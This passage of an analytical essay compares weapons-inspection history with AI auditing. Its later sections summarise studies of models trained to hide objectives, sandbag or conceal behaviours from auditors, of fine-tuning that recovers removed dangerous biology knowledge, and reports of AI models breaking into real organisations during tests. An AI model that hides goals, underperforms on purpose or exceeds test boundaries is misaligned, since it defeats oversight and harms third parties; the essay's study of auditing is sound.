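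The second plant, Fordow, was inside a mountain near Qom. Iran told the IAEA about it on 21 September 2009, apparently after learning that Western intelligence had found it. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced its existence. Iran said it had been building the plant since 2007.

Inspectors found more of the evidence themselves at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran. Iran said it had made centrifuge parts there but had never used nuclear material. It refused to let inspectors take samples in the spring of 2003, then allowed sampling in August after renovating the building. Inspectors still found particles of enriched uranium. In October Iran admitted that it had begun testing centrifuges there with uranium about four years earlier.

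Some of the particles were highly enriched, which suggested that Iran had come much closer to bomb material than it admitted. The IAEA later traced most of these to second-hand centrifuge parts from Pakistan. Inspectors can use a particle to prove that enriched uranium was in a room, but they may still not know who enriched it.

In 2018 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, publicly accused Iran of keeping nuclear material in a warehouse at Turquz Abad, in Tehran. According to FDD (2018), a Washington research institute that is critical of Iran, Israel had already given the IAEA evidence about the site privately, but inspectors had not visited it. *Revealed* (Albright, Heinonen and colleagues, 2018) used commercial satellite images to show that Iran was emptying the warehouse. Inspectors took samples early in 2019. Albright, Burkhard and colleagues report that the IAEA found particles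 of processed natural uranium (*Presence of Undeclared Natural Uranium at the Turquz-Abad Nuclear Weaponization Storage Location*, 2019). Inspectors therefore detected the uranium despite the delay, but by then they could no longer examine whatever the warehouse had contained.

### A false alarm in Iraq

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return for nearly four years. Analysts abroad had to rely on satellite images, evidence of Iraq's attempted purchases and the accounts of Iraqis who had left. Baute writes that the analysts took the most pessimistic readings of unclear intelligence at face value.

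In 2002 GlobalSecurity.org, a research group, published a satellite image of new buildings at Tuwaitha in Iraq. According to Brown, an analyst with the group, Iraq denied any military purpose and took journalists around selected parts of the site. The image could not show what was happening indoors, and the tour could not rule out weapons work in the parts the journalists did not see.

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and had active chemical and biological ones. Inspectors returned in November and could check the specific claims behind this judgement.

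- **Aluminium tubes.** American analysts thought Iraq wanted them for centrifuges. The IAEA studied Iraqi designs, purchasing records and factories, and found that they fitted a programme to make small artillery rockets.
- **Uranium from Niger.** The IAEA examined letters that supposedly described a sale and found that they were forgeries.
- **Mobile biological laboratories.** An Iraqi refugee in Germany, codenamed Curveball, had described trucks driving in and out of a building that produced biological agents. Inspectors went there in February 2003 and found a wall where he had said the trucks passed through. He later admitted that he had made the story up.

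The IAEA carried out more than 200 inspections at over 140 sites. Its staff also searched the files and computers of Iraqi trading companies, whose purchases would probably have revealed a revived programme. Kelley, a scathing critic of the Western claims, says these records helped to disprove them. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council there was no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, but that inspectors needed more time to finish.

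They did not get it, because the United States and its allies invaded later that month. Kelley and Baute had both helped to run the inspections, so they are not neutral judges of them. The best confirmation comes from the Iraq Survey Group, which the American government set up after the invasion to find the weapons. It searched the occupied country for more than a year and concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991 and had no significant stocks of chemical or biological weapons.

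UN inspectors found one violation, a missile that flew further than the 150 kilometres allowed, and began destroying the stock. They could not account for all of Iraq's old chemical and biological weapons, which was largely Iraq's own fault. It had secretly destroyed many weapons in 1991 and then lied about the details. For example, it claimed to have destroyed 89 long-range missiles when it had destroyed 83, to hide its attempts to build its own missiles. By 2003 it was mostly telling the truth about having no weapons, but it could not prove what had happened to the old ones.

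Kamel had said in 1995 that all the weapons were gone. In August 2002 the American vice-president, Dick Cheney, cited Kamel's defection as a reason to distrust inspections, without mentioning this statement.

### What broke the deceptions

Each method of exposing a deception worked in some of these cases and failed or misled people in others.

| Method | Where it worked | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
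| Samples | North Korea's plutonium; Iran's workshop and warehouse | Did not reveal how much plutonium North Korea had, or who had enriched Iran's uranium |
| Records | Iraq's growth media and bomb design; trading company files in 2003 | Iraq falsified its figures for destroyed missiles |
| Defectors and other informants | Biopreparat; Iraq's biological weapons; Natanz | Curveball's mobile laboratories |
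| Satellites and aircraft | Iraq's buried magnets; North Korea's waste sites; the emptying of Iran's warehouse | New buildings at Tuwaitha in 2002 |
| Free choice of site | The calutron convoy; the false alarm of 2002–03 | Al Hakam, which UNSCOM could visit at any time |

Inspectors entered Tuwaitha, Al Hakam and the Soviet institutes but could not prove what was happening there. They succeeded when they could choose where to go, measure something the host had not prepared for, or follow a tip from outside. Most discoveries began with such a tip. North Korea is the clearest exception, though even there inspectors used satellite images to decide where to look next.

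Tips and visits also depended on each other. Photographs of discs did not prove that Iraq was enriching uranium until inspectors caught up with the convoy, and for years nobody could disprove Curveball's story because nobody could visit the building. The IAEA now makes this kind of comparison in its yearly assessments. It checks what a state reports against what inspectors collect and against information from other sources, including news reports, trade data and other governments (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*).

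Insiders can reveal what sensors cannot detect, such as the purpose of a laboratory, but they have their own interests and blind spots. Kamel told UNSCOM that Iraq had ended its VX programme after its war with Iran finished in 1988, but the documents showed that the programme had continued until 1990. He also called an Iraqi scientist who had left the country "a professional liar". Officials had reason to be cautious about Pasechnik until a second insider supported his account. Informants are most useful when they name a place or document that inspectors can check.

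The chance that someone reveals a secret depends partly on how many people know it. Suppose, for illustration, that each of them has a one in 10,000 chance of revealing it in any year, independently of the others. If 1,000 people know, the chance that at least one talks within ten years is about 63%. If 50 know, it is about 5%. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people, but the state kept most of them from seeing the whole programme and could punish anyone who spoke.

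Like the record of treaty monitoring, the table includes only deceptions that were discovered, so it cannot show what share of all deceptions these methods would catch. It probably also overrepresents large programmes that needed many staff and imports. Iraq's nuclear programme might have stayed hidden longer if Iraq had not invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed.

Kelley describes two other countries that illustrate the gap. South Africa built seven nuclear devices in the 1980s, secretly dismantled them by 1991, and voluntarily revealed the programme in 1993. Western intelligence agencies had a good view of Libya's dealings with a Pakistani smuggling network, but were surprised to find drawings for a bomb when Libya gave up its programme in 2003. False alarms have a selection problem too. The claims about Iraq were thoroughly disproved only because an army occupied the country, and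 other mistaken suspicions may never be tested as thoroughly.

### The model a developer chooses to show

An AI company could mislead an auditor much as Iraq misled inspectors at Tuwaitha, by offering one model for testing while using a more capable one internally. The auditor's report might be accurate about the model tested and still be misleading about the company. Much as Iran renovated the workshop in Tehran, the company could also show only the final version of a model, after further training had suppressed a dangerous behaviour seen in earlier versions.

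The nearest equivalent to choosing a site would be letting the auditor choose from a list of all the company's models and checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training). But the company would write that list, so the auditor would need something to check it against. Records of computing use could serve the same purpose as records of Iraq's growth media imports. If a company's chips had done 100 units of work in a year and its declared activities explained only 60, the auditor could ask about the other 40. Some of that work might have been failed experiments, just as hospitals had used some of Iraq's growth media, but the company would have to account for it.

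Krawec thinks a compulsory inventory of data-centre hardware would be hard to achieve soon, because it would need an authority with the power to demand it. A public database of company announcements, research papers, patents and chip shipments would be easier, since nobody would need a developer's permission to build one.

AI auditors cannot rely on physical traces as weapons inspectors can. Uranium particles survived the renovation in Tehran, but a company can delete a checkpoint and leave no trace except in logs that it also controls. Auditors do have one advantage over weapons inspectors, because a short cryptographic fingerprint, calculated from a model's weights, can confirm that two files are identical. An auditor with access to both the tested and the released model could use it to check that they were the same, but this would not reveal another model that the company had never disclosed.

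AI auditors also don't routinely receive spy photographs from governments, as the IAEA does, so they depend more on employees who are willing to talk. These employees can usually resign without fleeing the country, but perhaps only a handful would know that their company had swapped a model or left one off a list.

Someone in Baghdad always knew where the magnets were and could have told inspectors, but no insider can warn them about a model that behaves well only in tests if its developers have not noticed.

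## Why governments and companies refuse inspectors

Governments that refuse inspectors often say the visits would help spies. Some have been hiding violations, but others have had real secrets unrelated to the agreement. One way to judge an objection is to see how the government responds when the other side addresses it, or when inspectors ask to visit the government's own sites.

### Three inspections or seven

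The Soviet Union changed its position on test-ban inspections several times. Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* records that in August 1960 Moscow offered three inspections a year, while the United States suggested 20. In November 1961 Moscow withdrew the offer, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". According to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President Kennedy in December 1962 to accept inspections again. Khrushchev believed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had said two to four a year would be enough, but Dean said he had mentioned eight to ten.

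The United States lowered its demand to ten inspections a year and then to seven, but Khrushchev would not accept more than three. In April 1963 the American and British ambassadors proposed a compromise. Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a newspaper report from that month, described it as about 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year.

The difference between three and seven inspections mattered. Suppose seismometers recorded 50 events a year in the Soviet Union that could have been earthquakes or explosions, and that five were secret tests. Inspectors who chose events at random would have a 28% chance of visiting at least one test site with three inspections, and a 55% chance with seven. They could improve their chances by choosing the most suspicious events, but even seven inspections would not guarantee finding a test.

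American officials disagreed about how many on-site inspections they needed, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The government argued that the Soviet Union could hide underground tests below five kilotons. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, from March 1963, argued that better seismology had already made the American demand look unnecessary. But Kennedy needed two thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty.

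On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev proposed banning tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which would avoid the question of inspections. Negotiators in Moscow then finished the treaty in 12 days, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The United States and the Soviet Union kept testing underground for more than 25 years.

The Soviet fear of spying was probably sincere. American U-2 planes had been photographing the country until Soviet forces shot one down in May 1960. But Moscow seems to have used inspections as a bargaining chip as well. It was willing to accept three in 1960, none in 1961 and three again in 1962, which is hard to explain if it saw every visit as an intolerable risk.

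### The American retreat on chemical inspections

In April 1984 US Vice-President George Bush presented a draft treaty banning chemical weapons. It would have let inspectors into any military or government-owned site at 24 hours' notice, with no right of refusal. The Soviet Union called this unfair, because its government owned nearly everything while private American companies would be exempt. Some American officials had reportedly supported the plan because they expected the Soviets to reject it.

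In August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted mandatory challenge inspections. American officials then had to consider that foreign inspectors might arrive at bases that held secret aircraft or intelligence equipment. In July 1991 the United States, with Britain, Australia and Japan, proposed weaker rules that let the host restrict access within a site. The final convention still barred hosts from refusing inspections but added managed access.

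The 1984 offer looks at least partly tactical, but the retreat looks sincere because it meant abandoning a position Washington had defended in public for seven years. The problem also proved partly solvable. Britain held practice inspections at its own military sites and found that hosts could protect most secrets with covers and negotiated access while still showing inspectors a good deal.

### The biological protocol of 2001

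The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspection system, and in 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add one. The draft required states to declare certain laboratories and accept short visits, during which the host would largely decide what visitors saw. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. American negotiators argued that the protocol would not catch cheats but would expose the secrets of drug companies and laboratories working on defences against biological weapons. Daley adds that members also disagreed about export controls.

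The same inspection can be both too weak and too intrusive. A visitor to a vaccine plant might learn how a company grows a valuable microbe without being able to tell whether the plant had ever made a weapon. Drug companies also worried about samples, since someone who took a few living cells could grow the whole strain. The chemical industry had accepted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it had less to lose from sampling.

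The biodefence objection was sincere, because the United States had secret work to protect. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that the country had secretly built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb and a small germ factory made from commercially available equipment. American officials said this was lawful defensive research, but some arms control experts thought it broke the convention or came close to it. Because its legality was disputed, this was also the kind of work that inspectors would have most needed to see.

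### Spies among the inspectors in Iraq

Iraq complained throughout the 1990s that UNSCOM, the UN inspection body, was full of spies. UNSCOM depended on staff, equipment and intelligence from member governments. From 1996 its inspectors intercepted Iraqi radio messages to find out how Iraq was hiding evidence. The security units that moved the evidence also protected Saddam Hussein, so the same messages were useful to a government that wanted to overthrow him.

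In 1999 the *Washington Post* reported that American intelligence had hidden listening equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras, and had used it to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military without UNSCOM's knowledge. American and British air strikes in December 1998 had hit many buildings that belonged to Iraq's security services.

Iraq's objection was therefore correct, though it had also used the objection as an excuse to keep inspectors away from evidence of real violations. UNMOVIC, which replaced UNSCOM at the end of 1999, employed its inspectors as UN staff instead of borrowing them from governments. This made their loyalties clearer, but it could not stop a government from recruiting one of them.

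### Russia ends New START inspections

Russia's stated reasons for keeping American inspectors out changed within a year. Both countries had stopped New START inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19, and Russia refused when the United States tried to restart them in 2022. *New START Treaty* (2026), by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, says that Western sanctions and travel restrictions made it difficult for Russian teams to reach American sites. The complaint was reasonable because the treaty was based on equal access, but visas and flight permits could have solved the problem.

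In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START altogether. NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, notes that he cited American support for Ukraine, which no travel arrangement could change. He also raised a more serious security objection, saying that NATO experts had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases with drones and that it was absurd for NATO members to ask to inspect such bases. But the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that Russia also stopped exchanging data on its stockpile, which suggests that it wanted to pressure Washington as well as protect its bases.

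Without inspections, American satellites could not show how many warheads each missile carried. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia "may have exceeded" the deployed warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. Inspectors who could open a missile's nose cone might have given a clearer answer.

In September 2025 Russia offered to respect New START's main limits for another year, without verification. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 before the United States had responded. In late September 2026 the Kremlin was still complaining that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*. Putin, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have since agreed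 in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to Blinova (2026), in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, another Russian state media report. Such a statement does not grant any inspection rights.

### Iran after the strikes

Iran has a stronger claim that inspections could endanger it. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and nuclear facilities came under attack again in the war that began on 28 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) explains that Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the first strikes. Iran later allowed occasional visits to undamaged sites, but refused access to the bombed ones and gave no updated account of its nuclear material. In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council,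 where Russia and China can veto any action.

Iranian officials have given several reasons:

- In August the head of Iran's atomic agency said that inspectors could not visit damaged sites until there was an agreed procedure for inspections in wartime, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026), from Iranian state media.
- In September Iran's ambassador to the IAEA said that the strikes had made safe access "materially impossible". The president said that Iran would accept verification, but only as part of a diplomatic agreement.
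- In November Iran turned down even talks about resuming inspections, citing the security situation, according to News.at's *Iran lehnt Vorschlag für Gespräche zu Atominspektionen ab* (2026).
- On 18 November it argued that information from inspections could reach the United States, which sits on the IAEA's board, and help to plan attacks. EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026) reports that Iran also pointed to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme.

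The American military had announced the $20 million reward earlier that month, for information about "facilities, equipment, and associated personnel" (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Iran Slams US’s ‘Repugnant’ $20Mn Reward for Nuclear Info*, 2026). An IAEA inspector would be well placed to collect this information, and after what happened in Iraq, the fear that an inspector might pass it on is not far-fetched.

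The refusal also leaves a large stock of uranium unchecked. The IAEA last estimated the stock at 440.9 kilograms, as of 13 June 2025. At 60% enrichment, this contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the agency's significant quantity. Inspectors would normally check such material about once a month. On 19 November 2026, after 17 months without access to the stock, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical obstacle to the inspectors' return. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the Bushehr power station.

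Bushehr is a well-known site, so a visit there would give an attacker little new information, but it wouldn't help the IAEA find the missing uranium either. A government that feared another attack would admit inspectors only there, and so would one hiding material for a bomb. The IAEA has asked Iran for "incremental steps", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran's response to a limited proposal that kept locations secret would be better evidence of its motives than its response to a demand for full access.

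### Weights and trade secrets

AI companies similarly fear that an inspection could help someone steal a model's weights. A thief who copied them would have the whole product and could remove its safeguards. Interfaces that let auditors study a model without copying it reduce this danger, but more limited access can also leak secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that auditors can work out details of a model's architecture from the probabilities it assigns to words. Auditors who test safeguards also learn how to get round them, and a dishonest auditor could use an unrestricted model to plan a cyberattack.

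A thief could steal a model's weights without going through an auditor. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, cites a RAND scale of five security levels and finds that no AI company had yet reached the third, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Companies may have improved since then, but one that still cannot stop its own staff from taking the weights has a weak case for treating auditors as the main threat.

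A different problem arises when rivals use the same auditor. For a single study, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). Charnock and colleagues warn that auditors could unintentionally pass know-how between companies. An auditor who has seen how one company solved a problem might draw on that solution when advising a competitor.

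METR tries to prevent this with need-to-know rules. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its outputs. They refer to the model by an animal codename, even in conversations where everyone knows which company made it. New staff practise answering awkward questions. METR warns them not to confirm that they lack access to a model, because a listener could work out by elimination which models they can access.

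### When the auditor is the weak point

METR (2026) later disclosed two security incidents that tested these precautions. In March 2026 a researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. An app written with AI had a flaw that switched off its login check, which left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server and asked one of the agents for its API key, the credential that let it use AI models. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits. METR was slow to notice, partly because its normal tests use so much computing and partly because the developer had provided the credits for free.

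In May, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models began probing METR's systems and trying to trick its staff into revealing their passwords. Around the same time, a bug in a public METR website made it possible to read a database of unpublished test results. The database was supposed to exclude sensitive models, but someone had included some of their data by mistake. METR took the site down during the attack and restored it a few days later without noticing the bug, which an outside security researcher eventually reported.

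METR found no evidence that anyone had accessed sensitive information in either incident. That finding is not fully independent, because METR investigated with its own security consultants and showed its account to several AI companies before publication. Need-to-know rules helped in March because the researcher had no access to secret models, and so no key to them that an attacker could steal. The rules failed in May, when sensitive data ended up in the wrong place. METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public websites from its internal systems.

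An enclosed workplace would have made the May mistake less dangerous, because sensitive test results could have stayed on the company's computers. Two METR employees and a contractor have already worked this way, spending six days on OpenAI's premises to examine an incident, according to a METR account reposted by beSpacific (2026). Charnock and colleagues suggest document rooms, escorts and temporary accounts that expire automatically. These measures cannot stop auditors from remembering what they saw, and they let the company watch what the auditors look at. The company must also provide staff to run them.

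Outside testing can put other organisations at risk too. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models reached the internet from or through outside firms' test environments and broke into the systems of three real organisations. Willison (2026) reports that Google's Gemini also hacked three companies during a test run by the firm Irregular, and that Irregular was involved in similar incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. A firm that tests models for several companies can therefore repeat a mistake with each of them. But refusing outside testers would not remove the risk, because companies that run such tests themselves also need secure test environments.

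### Shared data centres and rival states

Inspecting a data centre can expose government secrets as well as commercial ones, because the same chips may be used for both government and commercial work. Daley notes that, to check the size of one training run, inspectors might need to know how many chips there are, how they are connected and how busy they have been. From this they could learn how quickly the country could redirect its computing power in a crisis, and which sites do national security work.

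Distrust between the United States and China makes it harder to agree on inspections. A government that opposed monitoring because it expected a lasting lead could cite the risk of spying, sincerely or not, without admitting that it wanted to win the AI race.

China might also suspect inspectors of helping to enforce American export controls. Belfield proposes an international agency that would inspect data centres, and only countries whose rules it had approved could get advanced chips. Inspections could also check for smuggled chips. Disputes over export controls had already complicated the biological weapons talks.

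| Objection to AI inspection | Closest precedent | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors could help someone steal weights | Drug companies' fear of losing a microbe in 2001 | Stolen weights can be copied and put to use almost at once |
| Shared auditors could pass secrets to rivals | UNSCOM's second use by American intelligence | The auditor may leak know-how by accident |
| Data centres hold state secrets | The American retreat on chemical inspections | A cover can hide a secret machine, but inspectors may need a chip's records to tell what it was doing |
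| The United States and China distrust each other | The test-ban quotas of 1963 | Negotiators could leave underground tests out; outsiders can see a large data centre, but not what it is training |

### A company's secrets and a state's sovereignty

A state can usually refuse an inspection it hasn't agreed to, because there is usually no higher authority that can order it to admit inspectors. The UN Security Council can do so in exceptional cases, as it did with Iraq after a war. A company has no comparable right against its own government, which can make inspections a condition of doing business. Governments already inspect banks, drug factories and nuclear power stations, even though they all have secrets to protect.

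Companies have legal protections. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in, although it has allowed exceptions for closely regulated businesses such as gun dealers. In 1984 it ruled that the government might owe a company compensation for revealing trade secrets it had promised to protect. These rulings limit how inspectors enter and what the government does with the information, but they do not give companies a general right to keep inspectors out.

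A company can more easily refuse inspectors from abroad, because its government may regard the model weights as a national asset and refuse on its behalf on grounds of sovereignty. Private auditors are the least able to insist on access, since they usually come by invitation.

The risk of stolen weights is the companies' most serious objection because the theft could harm people outside the company. But it is mainly a reason to control how inspectors work, not to refuse them. A company that already lets a thousand employees use an unreleased model would struggle to explain why three screened auditors could not test it in a locked room in the same building.

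## Experiments that vary how much the inspector may see

Past inspections rarely show how much a verifier misses when refused access, because nobody can rerun them with that access granted. In a controlled trial, the organisers already know which warheads are fake or which AI models have something hidden in them. They can give groups of inspectors different levels of access and count what each group catches.

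### Real and fake warheads

In 1963 the US government set up Project Cloud Gap to test whether proposed disarmament measures would work. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Project CLOUD GAP*, the project culminated in Field Test 34 in the summer of 1967. The United States had proposed that both superpowers dismantle nuclear weapons in front of inspectors and transfer the uranium to peaceful uses. American officials wanted to know whether inspectors could tell real weapons from fakes, and how many design secrets they would learn while trying.

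The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) reports an experiment in which the organisers mixed 40 real weapons awaiting retirement with 32 fakes and split them into four identical batches. The inspectors, nearly all serving military officers, worked in teams of two or four. Specialists from the Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the weapons plants, watched the inspectors and counted each piece of classified information that came into view. Other experts later scored how useful the information would be to a foreign state.

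| What inspectors could do | Weapons judged correctly | Fakes caught | Classified items exposed | Value of the secrets (experts' score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weigh and measure the outside | 48% | 3% | 34 | 9 |
| Also look through open access doors and use Geiger counters | 68% | 40% | 41 | 18 |
| Also take photographs and identify radioactive materials | 75% | 53% | 60 | 27 |
| Also study X-rays | 80% | 62% | 112 | 97 |

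Each batch held ten real weapons and eight fakes, so an inspector who called everything real would have been right 56% of the time. Teams that saw only the outside did worse, because they caught almost no fakes and wrongly rejected 15% of the real weapons. Only about one in seven of the items they called fake was actually fake. Teams with X-rays rejected 5% of the real weapons, and about nine in ten of the items they called fake were fake.

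Most of the improvement came from the open doors and the Geiger counters. X-rays exposed another 52 classified items but raised the share of fakes caught only from 53% to 62%. Even that gain is uncertain, because the four-person teams judged 89% of weapons correctly before they had X-rays and 78% with them.

A count of secrets is a crude measure of the harm because it includes some secrets more than once and weights minor and major details equally. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Project Cloud Gap* (1967), a staff memo written soon after the test, warned that even a Geiger counter had revealed "extremely sensitive" design information. Inspectors also learned things that nobody had tried to hide. They could work out one weapon's radar frequency from the length of its antenna, and they deduced the dimensions of nuclear cores from empty shipping containers.

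The detection rates depend on which fakes the organisers built. They designed three of the four types to fail at successive levels of access and the fourth to pass at every level, so a cheat with better fakes would have fooled more teams. After the test, weapons specialists judged the same items on paper. They identified all of them correctly when they had complete details of the dismantling, but some were only 99% sure that the real weapons would have exploded with full force. The experts gave the secrets exposed by such access a score of 445, more than four times the score for X-rays.

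Closer access helped much less when the host controlled the instruments. Inspectors checked uranium and plutonium samples in the plants' own laboratories, where staff secretly swapped materials and altered equipment. The inspectors caught 7 of 187 falsified operations, and most of those came to light because equipment broke down or laboratory staff made a mistake. One technician remarked in front of them that someone had changed a part overnight. It made little difference whether the inspectors ran the tests themselves or only watched. A team of three professional scientists caught nothing. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency concluded that inspectors needed complete control of the laboratory.

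An AI auditor who studies a model's activations through the company's own software could be deceived in the same way. The AI experiments below did not test this risk, because the auditors could trust their tools.

The Atomic Energy Commission staff had doubted the value of the field test from the start. The proposed agreement was meant to move a fixed amount of material out of military use, so the staff thought fake weapons wouldn't matter if the material was real. To check the material, inspectors needed a trustworthy laboratory more than X-rays of warheads.

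### Searching for a planted behaviour

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, ran a similar trial on a language model. They trained it to seek high scores by exploiting flaws in the system that graded its answers, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then searched for the objective without knowing what it was. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only send queries, did not.

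The result fits the case for deeper access, but one failure is weak evidence, since that team may have been less skilled or less lucky. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so their success alone doesn't show which mattered more. The trial also included no innocent models, so it could not measure how often the teams would have raised a false alarm.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, which let them run more than 11,000 searches. They made 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, and planted one of 14 behaviours in each. Some versions subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They also trained the models not to confess. The investigator could always chat with the model, and in most searches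 it also had one other tool. It could then guess the behaviour up to ten times, and it succeeded if any guess was right.

With chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools, all query-based, raised success to between 52% and 58%. Each used another AI model to write many varied prompts. One had the target model continue ordinary text outside a conversation, another had it write the user's side of a conversation, and the third supplied the opening words of the target model's answer.

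Tools that read or altered the model's activations did worse. They raised average success from about 40% to 47% on the models easiest to audit, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on models trained more thoroughly against confession. One tool, meant to make the models more honest, cut overall success to 22%. Under it, models often admitted to faults they did not have, which sent the investigator after false leads.

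None of the internal tools helped to expose the models that favoured Anthropic's researchers, but a well-chosen query did. When a model had to write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who said they worked for Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies, and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

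These results weaken the case for giving auditors access to activations, at least with the tools available in early 2026. They don't weaken the case for fine-tuning or for access to training data, because Sheshadri and colleagues tested neither. Their query-based tools required more access than an ordinary customer may have, since a company can restrict its interface to normal conversation.

The investigator sometimes had the right evidence but failed to use it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the tests it had been given. An internal tool detected signals related to competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. A more capable investigator might therefore learn more from internal access.

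It might also get more out of queries. In two thirds of runs, investigators could have a model continue ordinary text but never did, which is partly why automating the prompts helped so much. On the models hardest to audit, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and average success was 22%. Neither queries nor internal tools would have given much assurance about those models.

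### Catching a model that underperforms

Sandbagging is harder to detect from suspicious answers, because a deliberate mistake can look exactly like an accidental one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a contest run by the UK's AI Security Institute with partners. One team prepared five models. Two scored worse than they could on some tests unless the input contained a secret signal. The other three did not sandbag but had harmless features meant to arouse suspicion, such as overusing double negatives.

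The second team had to identify the sandbaggers. For the first 160 person-hours, it could query the models and examine their activations but could not train them. It classified only one of the five models correctly, whereas calling every model honest would have classified three correctly. It suspected all three honest models and called one of the sandbaggers the only model that "should be deployed".

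The sandbagger that the team cleared had learned to imitate a weaker model, so its wrong answers looked natural. The team also tried prompts that might bring out hidden ability, but these often raised the honest models' scores as much as the sandbaggers'.

Access to the models' activations gave the team a better clue. The team had trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to distinguish honest statements from deceptive ones. The probes clearly flagged the sandbagger that the team cleared. But they also reacted to double negatives in other models. The team had no reliable way to tell useful evidence from a false alarm, so it didn't trust the probes enough to act on them.

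The team then had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. It trained them on a single correct answer from a test and checked whether their scores on the rest of the test rose. The sandbagger that the team had earlier cleared improved so much across several tests that the team now identified it. The team also stopped suspecting one honest model.

However, the team wrongly cleared the other sandbagger, which underperformed only on hacking challenges. The team had run out of time to train the model on those challenges. Taylor and colleagues later found that this training would have raised its score by about 35 percentage points. Overall, two of the team's five classifications were correct.

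Fine-tuning was better at restoring hidden ability than at proving that a model had hidden it. A model that had hidden nothing also gained 10 points on a science test after fine-tuning, which looked suspicious. An auditor who only wants to know whether a model is dangerous may not need to determine whether it hid its ability, because the higher score matters either way.

Only one team examined the five models, and it could fine-tune them only after weeks of work on them, so the improvement from one to two correct answers can't be credited to access alone. Queries had done much better in a practice round, when the sandbaggers were simpler and the honest models had no misleading quirks. In that round, queries exposed one of two sandbaggers, raised some suspicion about the other and produced no false alarms. How well queries work seems to depend heavily on how hard someone has tried to defeat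 them.

### Fine-tuning as a test of hidden ability

A developer may believe it has removed a dangerous ability from a model when it has only suppressed that ability. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared ways to tell the difference. They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model, and applied eight published methods intended to remove its knowledge of potentially dangerous biology, which produced 65 models at different stages of removal.

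They tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that changed only the input and six that changed the model's activations or weights. They measured success with a multiple-choice biology test on which random guessing scores about 25%. The table gives the results for the original model and for the best versions produced by four of the eight methods.

| Model | Score before attack | After best input attack | After best attack on activations or weights |
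|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

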